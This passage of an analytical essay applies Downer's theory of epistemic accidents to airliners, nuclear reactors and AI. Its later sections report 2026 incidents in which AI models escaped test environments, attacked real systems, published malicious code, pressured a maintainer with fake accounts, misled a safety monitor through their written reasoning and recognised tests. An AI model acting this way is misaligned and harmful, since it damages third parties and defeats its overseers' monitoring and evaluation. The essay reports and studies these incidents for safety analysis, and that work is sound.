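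A test in 2009 gave the engineers some support. Boeing bent the wings of a complete 787 airframe upwards to simulate the maximum load expected in service. Aerospace Testing International reports that just above that load, layers of carbon fibre began to separate where the wings joined the fuselage. The titanium fasteners were not transferring the load as designed, and Boeing's computer models had not predicted the problem. Boeing blamed manufacturing, while insiders blamed the design. Engineers modified the joint in 34 places, and in March 2010 the wings withstood 150 per cent of the maximum expected load.

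Spinardi and Slayton explain why years of flying with carbon-fibre rudders had taught engineers only so much about a carbon-fibre wing. Workers cut and join aluminium that already exists, but they create a composite as they make the part, so a much larger part is in effect a different material. The 787's engineers therefore depended on tests more than Downer's account suggests, and they found an error in a full-scale test before the aircraft carried passengers.

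The dispute matters because design stability, like innovativeness, is useful for prediction only if someone can judge it before an aircraft has a safety record.

Airliners also stay the same for reasons unrelated to safety. In the 1970s NASA began developing the propfan, an engine with thin, swept propeller blades, because studies suggested that it could cut fuel use by 30 to 50 per cent. General Electric flew its own version on a Boeing 727 in 1986. The engineering step was modest, but airlines worried about maintenance costs and noise, fuel prices fell, and General Electric's conventional engines were selling well. The executive in charge of engine development recalled that launching the new one would have been "killing our own business." Design stability may protect passengers, but where it exists because change is unprofitable, it could disappear when the market shifts.

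### Concorde

Downer's main evidence that the industry cannot easily repeat its success with a different design is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that flew from 1976 to 2003. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice as fast as today's jetliners. That speed required a double-delta wing, special heat-resistant alloys and an unprecedented cruising altitude. Because of the wing, Concorde landed at such a steep angle that its nose had to move so the pilots could see the runway.

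Concorde had only one serious accident in 27 years, the crash of Air France Flight 4590 near Paris on 25 July 2000. But only 14 of the aircraft entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in total. Downer concludes that Concorde was an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional airliners, and that regulators should have refused to approve it.

Concorde crashed once in 50,000 flights, and a single crash leaves the underlying rate very uncertain. For one observed event, the usual 95 per cent range for the expected number is 0.025 to 5.57. Over 50,000 flights, that means a crash rate between one in 2 million and one in 9,000. Compared with a risk of one in ten million, Concorde could have been anywhere from five to more than a thousand times as dangerous. Even if it had made the same number of flights without crashing, a rate as high as one in 17,000 would have been consistent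 with its record.

The record supports Downer's view that Concorde was less safe than other airliners. An aircraft with a risk of one in ten million per flight would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of crashing in 50,000 flights. This comparison slightly overstates the case because Concorde became an example of the dangers of innovation after it had crashed.

It is less clear that novelty caused the crash. French investigators at the BEA found that a tyre burst during the take-off run, probably after hitting a piece of metal, and that the aircraft crashed less than 90 seconds later. Their report, *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse*, traced the metal to a strip that workers in Houston had fitted to another aircraft without following the manufacturer's procedures. A 4.5-kilogram piece of tyre lay near the strip on the runway, along with a large part of the underside of a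 fuel tank. The tank had torn from the inside outwards. According to the BEA, an object piercing the tank could have produced a surge of pressure in the fuel, but this could not by itself explain the tear.

Concorde's unusual layout may have made the damage worse. Downer notes that it housed several engines together, which regulations forbid on other jetliners. But tyre failures were a familiar danger by 2000. Tyrepress' *Concorde "Had History Of Tyre Failures"* reports that tyres had burst on the runway 57 times since 1976, about once every 900 flights, and had damaged fuel tanks at least six times. Even if the way the tank tore was new, engineers already knew that a burst tyre could damage a tank.

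The crash was therefore closer to a failure of foresight than to an epistemic accident. The BEA recommended that authorities, manufacturers and operators strengthen their analysis of Concorde's in-service events and define corrective measures more quickly. Concorde's small fleet produced fewer lessons than the 737's, and fewer lessons from other aircraft applied to it, but six damaged fuel tanks were a substantial warning. The case shows the danger of weak recursive practice more clearly than the danger of unknown errors in a new design.

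### The 737 MAX and the missing bolts

The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder case for design stability because it revised one of the world's most familiar airliners. According to the Ford School's *Boeing 737 MAX*, the plane went through a more relaxed approval process that treated new 737s as largely the same as earlier ones. Boeing kept the 737's low frame but fitted larger engines, which had to sit further forward on the wings. This sometimes made the nose pitch up, so Boeing added MCAS, a new and dangerous software system that pushed the nose down.

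Each change looked small, but *The Emergence of Accidental Autonomy* (2020), a paper on the crashes, argues that several incremental changes can together affect safety, and that reusing an existing product or process can lead to poor design decisions. This is a serious problem for a regulator who relies on similarity, because an aircraft can resemble its predecessor in nearly every part and still behave differently in an emergency.

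In his 2024 article on Boeing, Downer argues that safety depends partly on the judgement of people inside the company, because regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for "light modifications" but can never define a light modification perfectly. People in the company must sometimes give up profitable changes without being able to prove that the changes are dangerous. He suspects that business managers had gained too much influence over Boeing's engineers. Understanding Society's *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure* (2019) describes similar problems, including too little power for engineers and a preference for low cost and speed over safety.

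If this is right, predictions based on service experience also rest on the assumption that the company will remain as careful as it was when it earned its record, and counting an aircraft type's past flights cannot confirm that.

Boeing also had a clear warning before the second crash, because a Lion Air MAX had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. According to MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024), Boeing at first focused on the airline's maintenance and suggested that the pilots were at fault. On 6 November it warned operators that false sensor readings could repeatedly push the nose down, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. The remedy was mainly instructions for pilots. Authorities around the world grounded the fleet of nearly 400 aircraft only after another MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, according to Communications of the ACM. The Comet had also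 gone back into service with an inadequate remedy before its second crash. Recursive practice protects passengers only if engineers correct the fault before it causes another accident.

The door panel that came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024 involved an even simpler mistake. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside it were empty. The NTSB concluded in 2025 that factory workers had opened the panel for a repair and not replaced crucial bolts. Manufacturers should have learned to prevent such mistakes before they begin what Downer calls the "march of nines", the effort to move from 99.99 per cent reliability to 99.999 per cent and beyond, in which engineers must consider events ten times rarer at each step.

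Downer treats the panel failure and the MAX crashes as signs that Boeing's culture has declined, though he cautions against drawing large conclusions from small samples. His caution is justified, because the misdrilled joint on Southwest Flight 812 dates from about 1996, so crude factory errors on Boeing aircraft are not new. Showing a decline would require comparing the rate of such errors over many years.

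### Nuclear reactors

Downer thinks that reactor engineers lack the experience that made airliners safe. The world had only about 400 commercial reactors in 2011. If all of them had run since 1954 without an accident, they would have accumulated about 23,000 reactor-years. From that record, engineers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that serious accidents happen less than once in about 7,600 reactor-years.

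Manufacturers claim far more than this. The French company Areva told a British regulator that its EPR reactor would suffer core damage about once in 1.6 million years, or roughly once in 14 billion hours (Downer and Ramana 2020, *Empires built on sand*). Supporting that claim through service experience alone would take about 4.8 million reactor-years without core damage, which 400 identical reactors would need 12,000 years to accumulate.

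The 400 reactors also differ widely. They use different coolants and operating principles, and each type has gone through several generations. Builders even adapt plants of the same model to local risks such as earthquakes and floods. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that those designs revealed little about the safety of other plants. Downer replies that if accidents elsewhere are irrelevant, years without accidents elsewhere must be irrelevant too. This is a strong objection to anyone who cites the industry's good years as evidence but dismisses its disasters.

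He concludes that nuclear regulators must actually predict reliability from tests and models, whereas aviation regulators only appear to. Reactors should also contain more undiscovered errors, because their engineers have had fewer chances to find them. Estimates he cites put the historical rate of serious meltdowns at about one in 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. Downer and Ramana say that catastrophic accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than official assessments predicted. This is a reason to distrust the methods behind figures like the one for the EPR, unless those methods have improved. It does not refute the EPR figure itself, because the EPR is a newer design than the reactors that melted down.

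The nuclear industry can reply that it doesn't have to wait for meltdowns to learn. Pumps fail and valves stick much more often than cores melt, and many plants use similar equipment. Three of the four failures Perrow counted at Three Mile Island had happened before. US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after that accident to share experience, and operators worldwide founded a similar association after Chernobyl. Downer grants that some lessons apply generally, such as not putting every backup generator underground. In his review of Macrae's book, he also wrote that reactor control rooms were among the places that could make better use of near misses.

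Shared experience probably makes ordinary equipment failures less dangerous. It helps less with rare external events, or with interactions specific to one design. Building many reactors to the same plan would make the lessons from one more relevant to the others, but a hidden flaw could then affect all of them.

Another reply is that a reactor can fail without causing a catastrophe. Over half the core melted at Three Mile Island, yet the plant released little radioactivity. If a core melted once in 3,000 reactor-years and other protections prevented a large release 99 times out of 100, a large release would happen once in 300,000 reactor-years. This assumes that the other protections keep working in whatever conditions damaged the core, but Fukushima showed that one event can defeat several protections. Building reactors far from cities and preparing to evacuate people are protections that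 depend less on knowing how an accident will begin.

For the same reason, Downer recommends paying more attention to the consequences of accidents. A 1957 US study examined what a major reactor accident could do, but after another study in 1975, regulators treated such accidents as too improbable to plan for. He argues that, as a result, US evacuation plans concentrate on small leaks, and the regulator's fallout models reached only 50 miles at the time of Fukushima. Downer and Ramana cite the Indian Point plant, 35 miles north of Manhattan, as a site chosen on the assumption that a catastrophic accident would not happen.

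Defenders of nuclear power could accept all these precautions and still want to build reactors. Downer suggests that societies may need to reconsider nuclear energy altogether once they accept that nobody can objectively know the probability of a meltdown. His argument gives good reason to distrust very low estimates of accident probability, but whether to build reactors also depends on how much harm a meltdown would do and on the dangers of other ways to produce electricity.

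## AI systems whose behaviour their developers do not fully understand

Developers of modern AI choose a learning procedure and a large body of data, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system performs well. Engineers design an airliner part by part and can usually say what each part is for, but nobody can work out everything an AI system will do by examining its numbers.

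Safety researchers had applied Downer's idea to such systems by 2022. They pointed out that a learning system contains assumptions people make when they choose and label the data, as well as others that training adds by picking up patterns nobody may have noticed. In a 2016 project, for example, researchers trained software to tell photographs of criminals from those of other people. The criminals' pictures came from the police and the others were ordinary portraits, so the software largely learned to detect smiles. It could pass any test that used pictures from the same two sources, because the test would share the flaw in the training data. De Havilland's fatigue test had a similar weakness, though a sceptical colleague could have spotted the problem with the photographs much more easily.

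### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) analyses 48 official reports, company documents and news articles about the crash, and sorts the sources of risk into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural domains.

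The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, a distance of nearly 100 metres at the car's final speed of 39 miles per hour. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it lost the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms. The car also had no automatic braking for an imminent crash, because Uber assumed the operator would intervene. The operator had looked away from the road for about a third of the drive.

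Uber had little reason to trust that assumption. Researchers had warned since 1983 that people who supervise automation become complacent, and Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one five months before the crash. Its operators also regularly encountered pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings, a situation the software was not designed to handle. The crash therefore does not meet Downer's definition. It does not have to meet that definition to fit Macrae's framework, in which epistemic risk is one of five contributors.

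### Accident theory in the AI papers of 2026

Recent papers that apply accident theory to AI rely more on Perrow and Vaughan than on Downer. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) uses Turner, Perrow and above all Vaughan. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses Perrow, Vaughan and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Neither paper cites Downer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws on Perrow, and cautions that anyone applying his theory to a particular AI system must identify the interactions involved.

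The theory investigators choose affects what they look for. Kroll and colleagues call it a common misconception that disasters are freak accidents and argue that people knew about the hazards beforehand and failed to act. Downer argues that this is sometimes untrue. But Kroll and colleagues come close to his position when they write that designers may consider fewer behaviours than the real system can produce.

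Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are vulnerable to the same drift as NASA before *Challenger*, with each release that causes no disaster making the next one easier to approve. They admit that the public record also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two, they suggest checking whether companies revise their safety policies after new safety findings or after moves by competitors. This would usefully test Vaughan's explanation, but it would not show whether an epistemic accident was developing, because a company could respond properly to every warning and still hold a false belief that no warning had exposed.

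### Ignorance that developers admit

AI developers acknowledge that they do not fully understand their models. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wrote in September 2026 that building tests to reveal every failure before release remains an unsolved problem. In Downer's terms, these gaps are known unknowns. A company that releases a model it admits it cannot explain has knowingly taken a risk, so if the model then fails unexpectedly, the failure does not prove a well-founded belief false.

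An AI failure can be an epistemic accident only if it happened because developers held a specific belief that was false despite good evidence for it. Kroll and colleagues describe a case that meets part of this standard. A model chose which patients should receive extra medical care, and its developers, who were trying to avoid bias, used the past cost of each patient's care to measure illness. Their belief that cost reflected illness was specific and looked sensible, since sicker people generally cost more to treat. But Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The evidence for the belief was not especially good, because anyone who had compared costs with diagnoses for each group could have found the error.

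A specific belief can also depend on known unknowns. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Security engineers expect software to contain such flaws, so they add further barriers and monitoring.

### Anthropic's models on real systems

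OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a fourth incident, from January. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models had internet access, although they had been told they did not.

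The open connection was a plain misconfiguration. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew that the connection was there. Nobody had properly tested the belief that the exercises were sealed off. The July report acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs in real time, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Anthropic thinks that none of them would have happened if the exercises had been sealed off.

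Anthropic's explanation of the models' behaviour is more relevant to Downer's argument. In July the company thought that the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise, and that the mistake was arguably reasonable given what the models had been told. Its evidence was the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not act as its developers intend.

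The September assessment withdrew this conclusion. It concentrated on a model called Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its chain of thought repeatedly described all this as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers tested that explanation in two ways:

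- They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the information it had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. The original chain of thought had clearly done so for about 1 per cent.
- They reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan, after adding evidence that the system was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs either way.

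The model did abandon the original plan when told explicitly that the target was live on the public internet, although in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to carry the plan out. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing and that its behaviour was reckless. The company also wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account.

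According to the July explanation, the model had apparently acted on a false belief that it had good reason to hold, which would resemble an epistemic accident if a model can hold beliefs. The September results make this implausible for Mythos 5, because its grounds for the belief were poor. In any case, Downer's definition concerns the beliefs of the people who build and approve a technology. Anthropic's mistaken explanation of the attacks does not make them an epistemic accident either, because the company formed it afterwards.

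A decision about training is a better candidate for an epistemic accident. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. Weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers the choice a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of the exercises scored an average of about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

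Anthropic's belief that it could safely leave out the exercises was specific and had some support from tests, but it was apparently false. The support was thin because none of the tests had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. The company had also reported milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, which fits Vaughan's explanation at least as well as Downer's. The failure, like that of Flight 243, involved both a misjudgement of how serious a known weakness could become and the neglect of an ordinary precaution.

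The model's written reasoning also misled a safeguard. Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor that it uses to find reckless behaviour would have caught the incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the written reasoning, it flagged about half. The monitor is meant to catch the model's failures, but the reasoning that accompanied this failure caused the monitor to fail too. Multiplying their separate failure rates would therefore have overstated the protection, as it does for redundant aircraft parts that share a cause of failure.

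### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar incident without any misconfiguration. Its *Incident Report* explains that it tests advanced models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it made 122 evaluation attempts on two hacking challenges. The institute counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute knows of no resulting harm.

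This arrangement was safe only if the models kept to the exercise when nothing forced them to. Open access was standard in the institute's hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so earlier tests may have given its staff some confidence. But OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face four days before these tests began, and the institute could have limited the connection to approved sites. In UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The incident was avoidable by that standard, regardless of what anyone believed about the model.

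*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes replaying the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 again often wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

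These findings undermine the natural explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it believed its targets were simulated. They do not show what would have stopped it outside the laboratory, because everyone in the replays really was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model has written that nothing is real.

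### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike the skin of a Comet, a language model may behave differently in a test because something in the test reveals that it is a test. This is a new form of the problem of relevance, in which being a test is itself one of the differences from actual use that matter.

UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in its replays, but also wrote more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

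A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a model causes harm in a proportion b of real situations, recognises a proportion q of tests, and never causes harm in a test it recognises. The rate of harm that testers measure is then

b × (1 − q)

A model might misbehave 10 per cent of the time in use, but never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5 per cent. If its successor misbehaves just as often in use but recognises 95 per cent of the tests, they will measure 0.5 per cent. The successor will look ten times safer, although it is just as dangerous in use.

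Simulated tests can also exaggerate the danger if models are more reckless when they treat their surroundings as unreal. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, every run in which a model did serious harm included reasoning that the infrastructure or the people were fake. Anthropic also found that its newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that they were in a simulation, which seems to conflict with the institute's result. Both findings may be right, because the set-ups differed and treating a scene as simulated is not quite the same as recognising a test.

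AI testers often cannot tell whether their results are too optimistic or too pessimistic, whereas the engineers who tested the Comet in a water tank knew that their result was too optimistic. More realistic tests should reduce the error, but Anthropic notes that small details can reveal that a test is a simulation, such as messages from supposed humans that read as if an AI had written them.

### How AI compares with aviation

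AI systems lack the stable design that makes an airliner's past record a guide to its future. Anthropic's four incidents happened between January and July 2026 and involved four different models. By September the company had two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even a small change can matter, since the two versions of Mythos 5 differed in only part of their training. Regulators struggled to decide which changes to the 737 were minor, and AI developers have no long record of earlier changes to guide them.

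One advantage of AI is that people use it on an enormous scale and computers record much of what happens. But even a huge record is weak evidence about a danger that arises only in conditions the record rarely contains. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts contained even superficial signs of internet access, and far fewer combined a live connection with instructions to attack something, so the search does not show that the failure rate in those conditions is less than one in 100 million. When UK AISI deliberately left the connection open, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five.

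Investigators can also replay an AI incident, which nobody could do with Flight 243. They can restart a model just before a harmful act, change one sentence and repeat the run many times. In one such experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were within the scope of its task. The model stopped in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier. Aircraft investigators can rarely isolate a cause so clearly. However, a model restarted in the middle of an attack may continue partly because of what it has already done, which limits the method.

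This ability should make recursive practice unusually fast. Anthropic has added tests based on the incidents and used them to compare its models. The table shows how often some of these models did serious harm in a simulated hacking exercise and tried to leave a restricted environment during ordinary programming tasks.

| Model | Serious harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave a restricted environment |
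|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models were much safer than Mythos 5 in both tests. They tried to leave the restricted environment less often than any of the older models, but in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact ranking, because the results depend on details of the automated testing. Still, the company seems to have largely corrected whatever made Mythos 5 unusual, but not to have made each new model safer in every respect.

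### How much support safety claims have

Some researchers want AI developers to make safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a sample case for a company it calls RobotCorp. One claim in the case is that the probability of harm without human malice is less than 1 in 20,000. The case splits this limit equally between harm from mistakes and harm from scheming by the AI, so the probability of each must be below 1 in 40,000. It leaves mistakes to a separate safety case.

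These numbers are targets that the evidence would have to meet, not measurements. To support a figure of 1 in 40,000 by testing alone, developers would need about 120,000 representative trials without a failure, and nobody yet knows how to make such trials representative. As with airliners, even a small chance that the argument is unsound could outweigh the stated risk. Writing the case down still helps critics see which claims lack evidence.

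The companies' own statements suggest that the evidence is incomplete. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5, and that its tests probably have other gaps. According to a passage quoted by the blog thezvi, OpenAI announced in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The stricter requirement is an improvement, but it does not itself provide that evidence.

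### Whether developers can reduce their ignorance

Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside a model, and is one way to reduce this ignorance. Barkett and colleagues argue that developers should treat it as a prerequisite for safety. If researchers could reliably see whether a model represents its targets as real, they would not need to trust what it writes, and a test would mislead them less if the model recognised it as a test.

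Anthropic used interpretability in its September assessment of the incidents, with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5 was sometimes less confident internally than its writing implied. However, the tool can produce false descriptions, and the researchers still put more trust in the chain of thought and the model's answers to questions. Interpretability also relies on assumptions about what the internal activity means, but it could expose some of the errors in behavioural tests if it fails for different reasons.

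Staged release, in which developers gradually expand a model's powers or the number of people who can use it, requires less understanding of the model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recommends it, along with several layers of defence, to protect against unknown unknowns. Experience with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, supports this. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic gave the model a 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only during the monitored internal use that followed. Barkett and colleagues add that developers should need positive evidence of safety to move to the next stage, so that nobody has to prove danger to stop the rollout.

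The case for staged release resembles the one reliability engineers would make for flying a few aircraft before a large fleet. Staged release works only if somebody notices the early failures. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August, and two of the organisations affected by the other incidents had detected nothing before the company contacted them. Between January and August, Anthropic continued to test and release new models.
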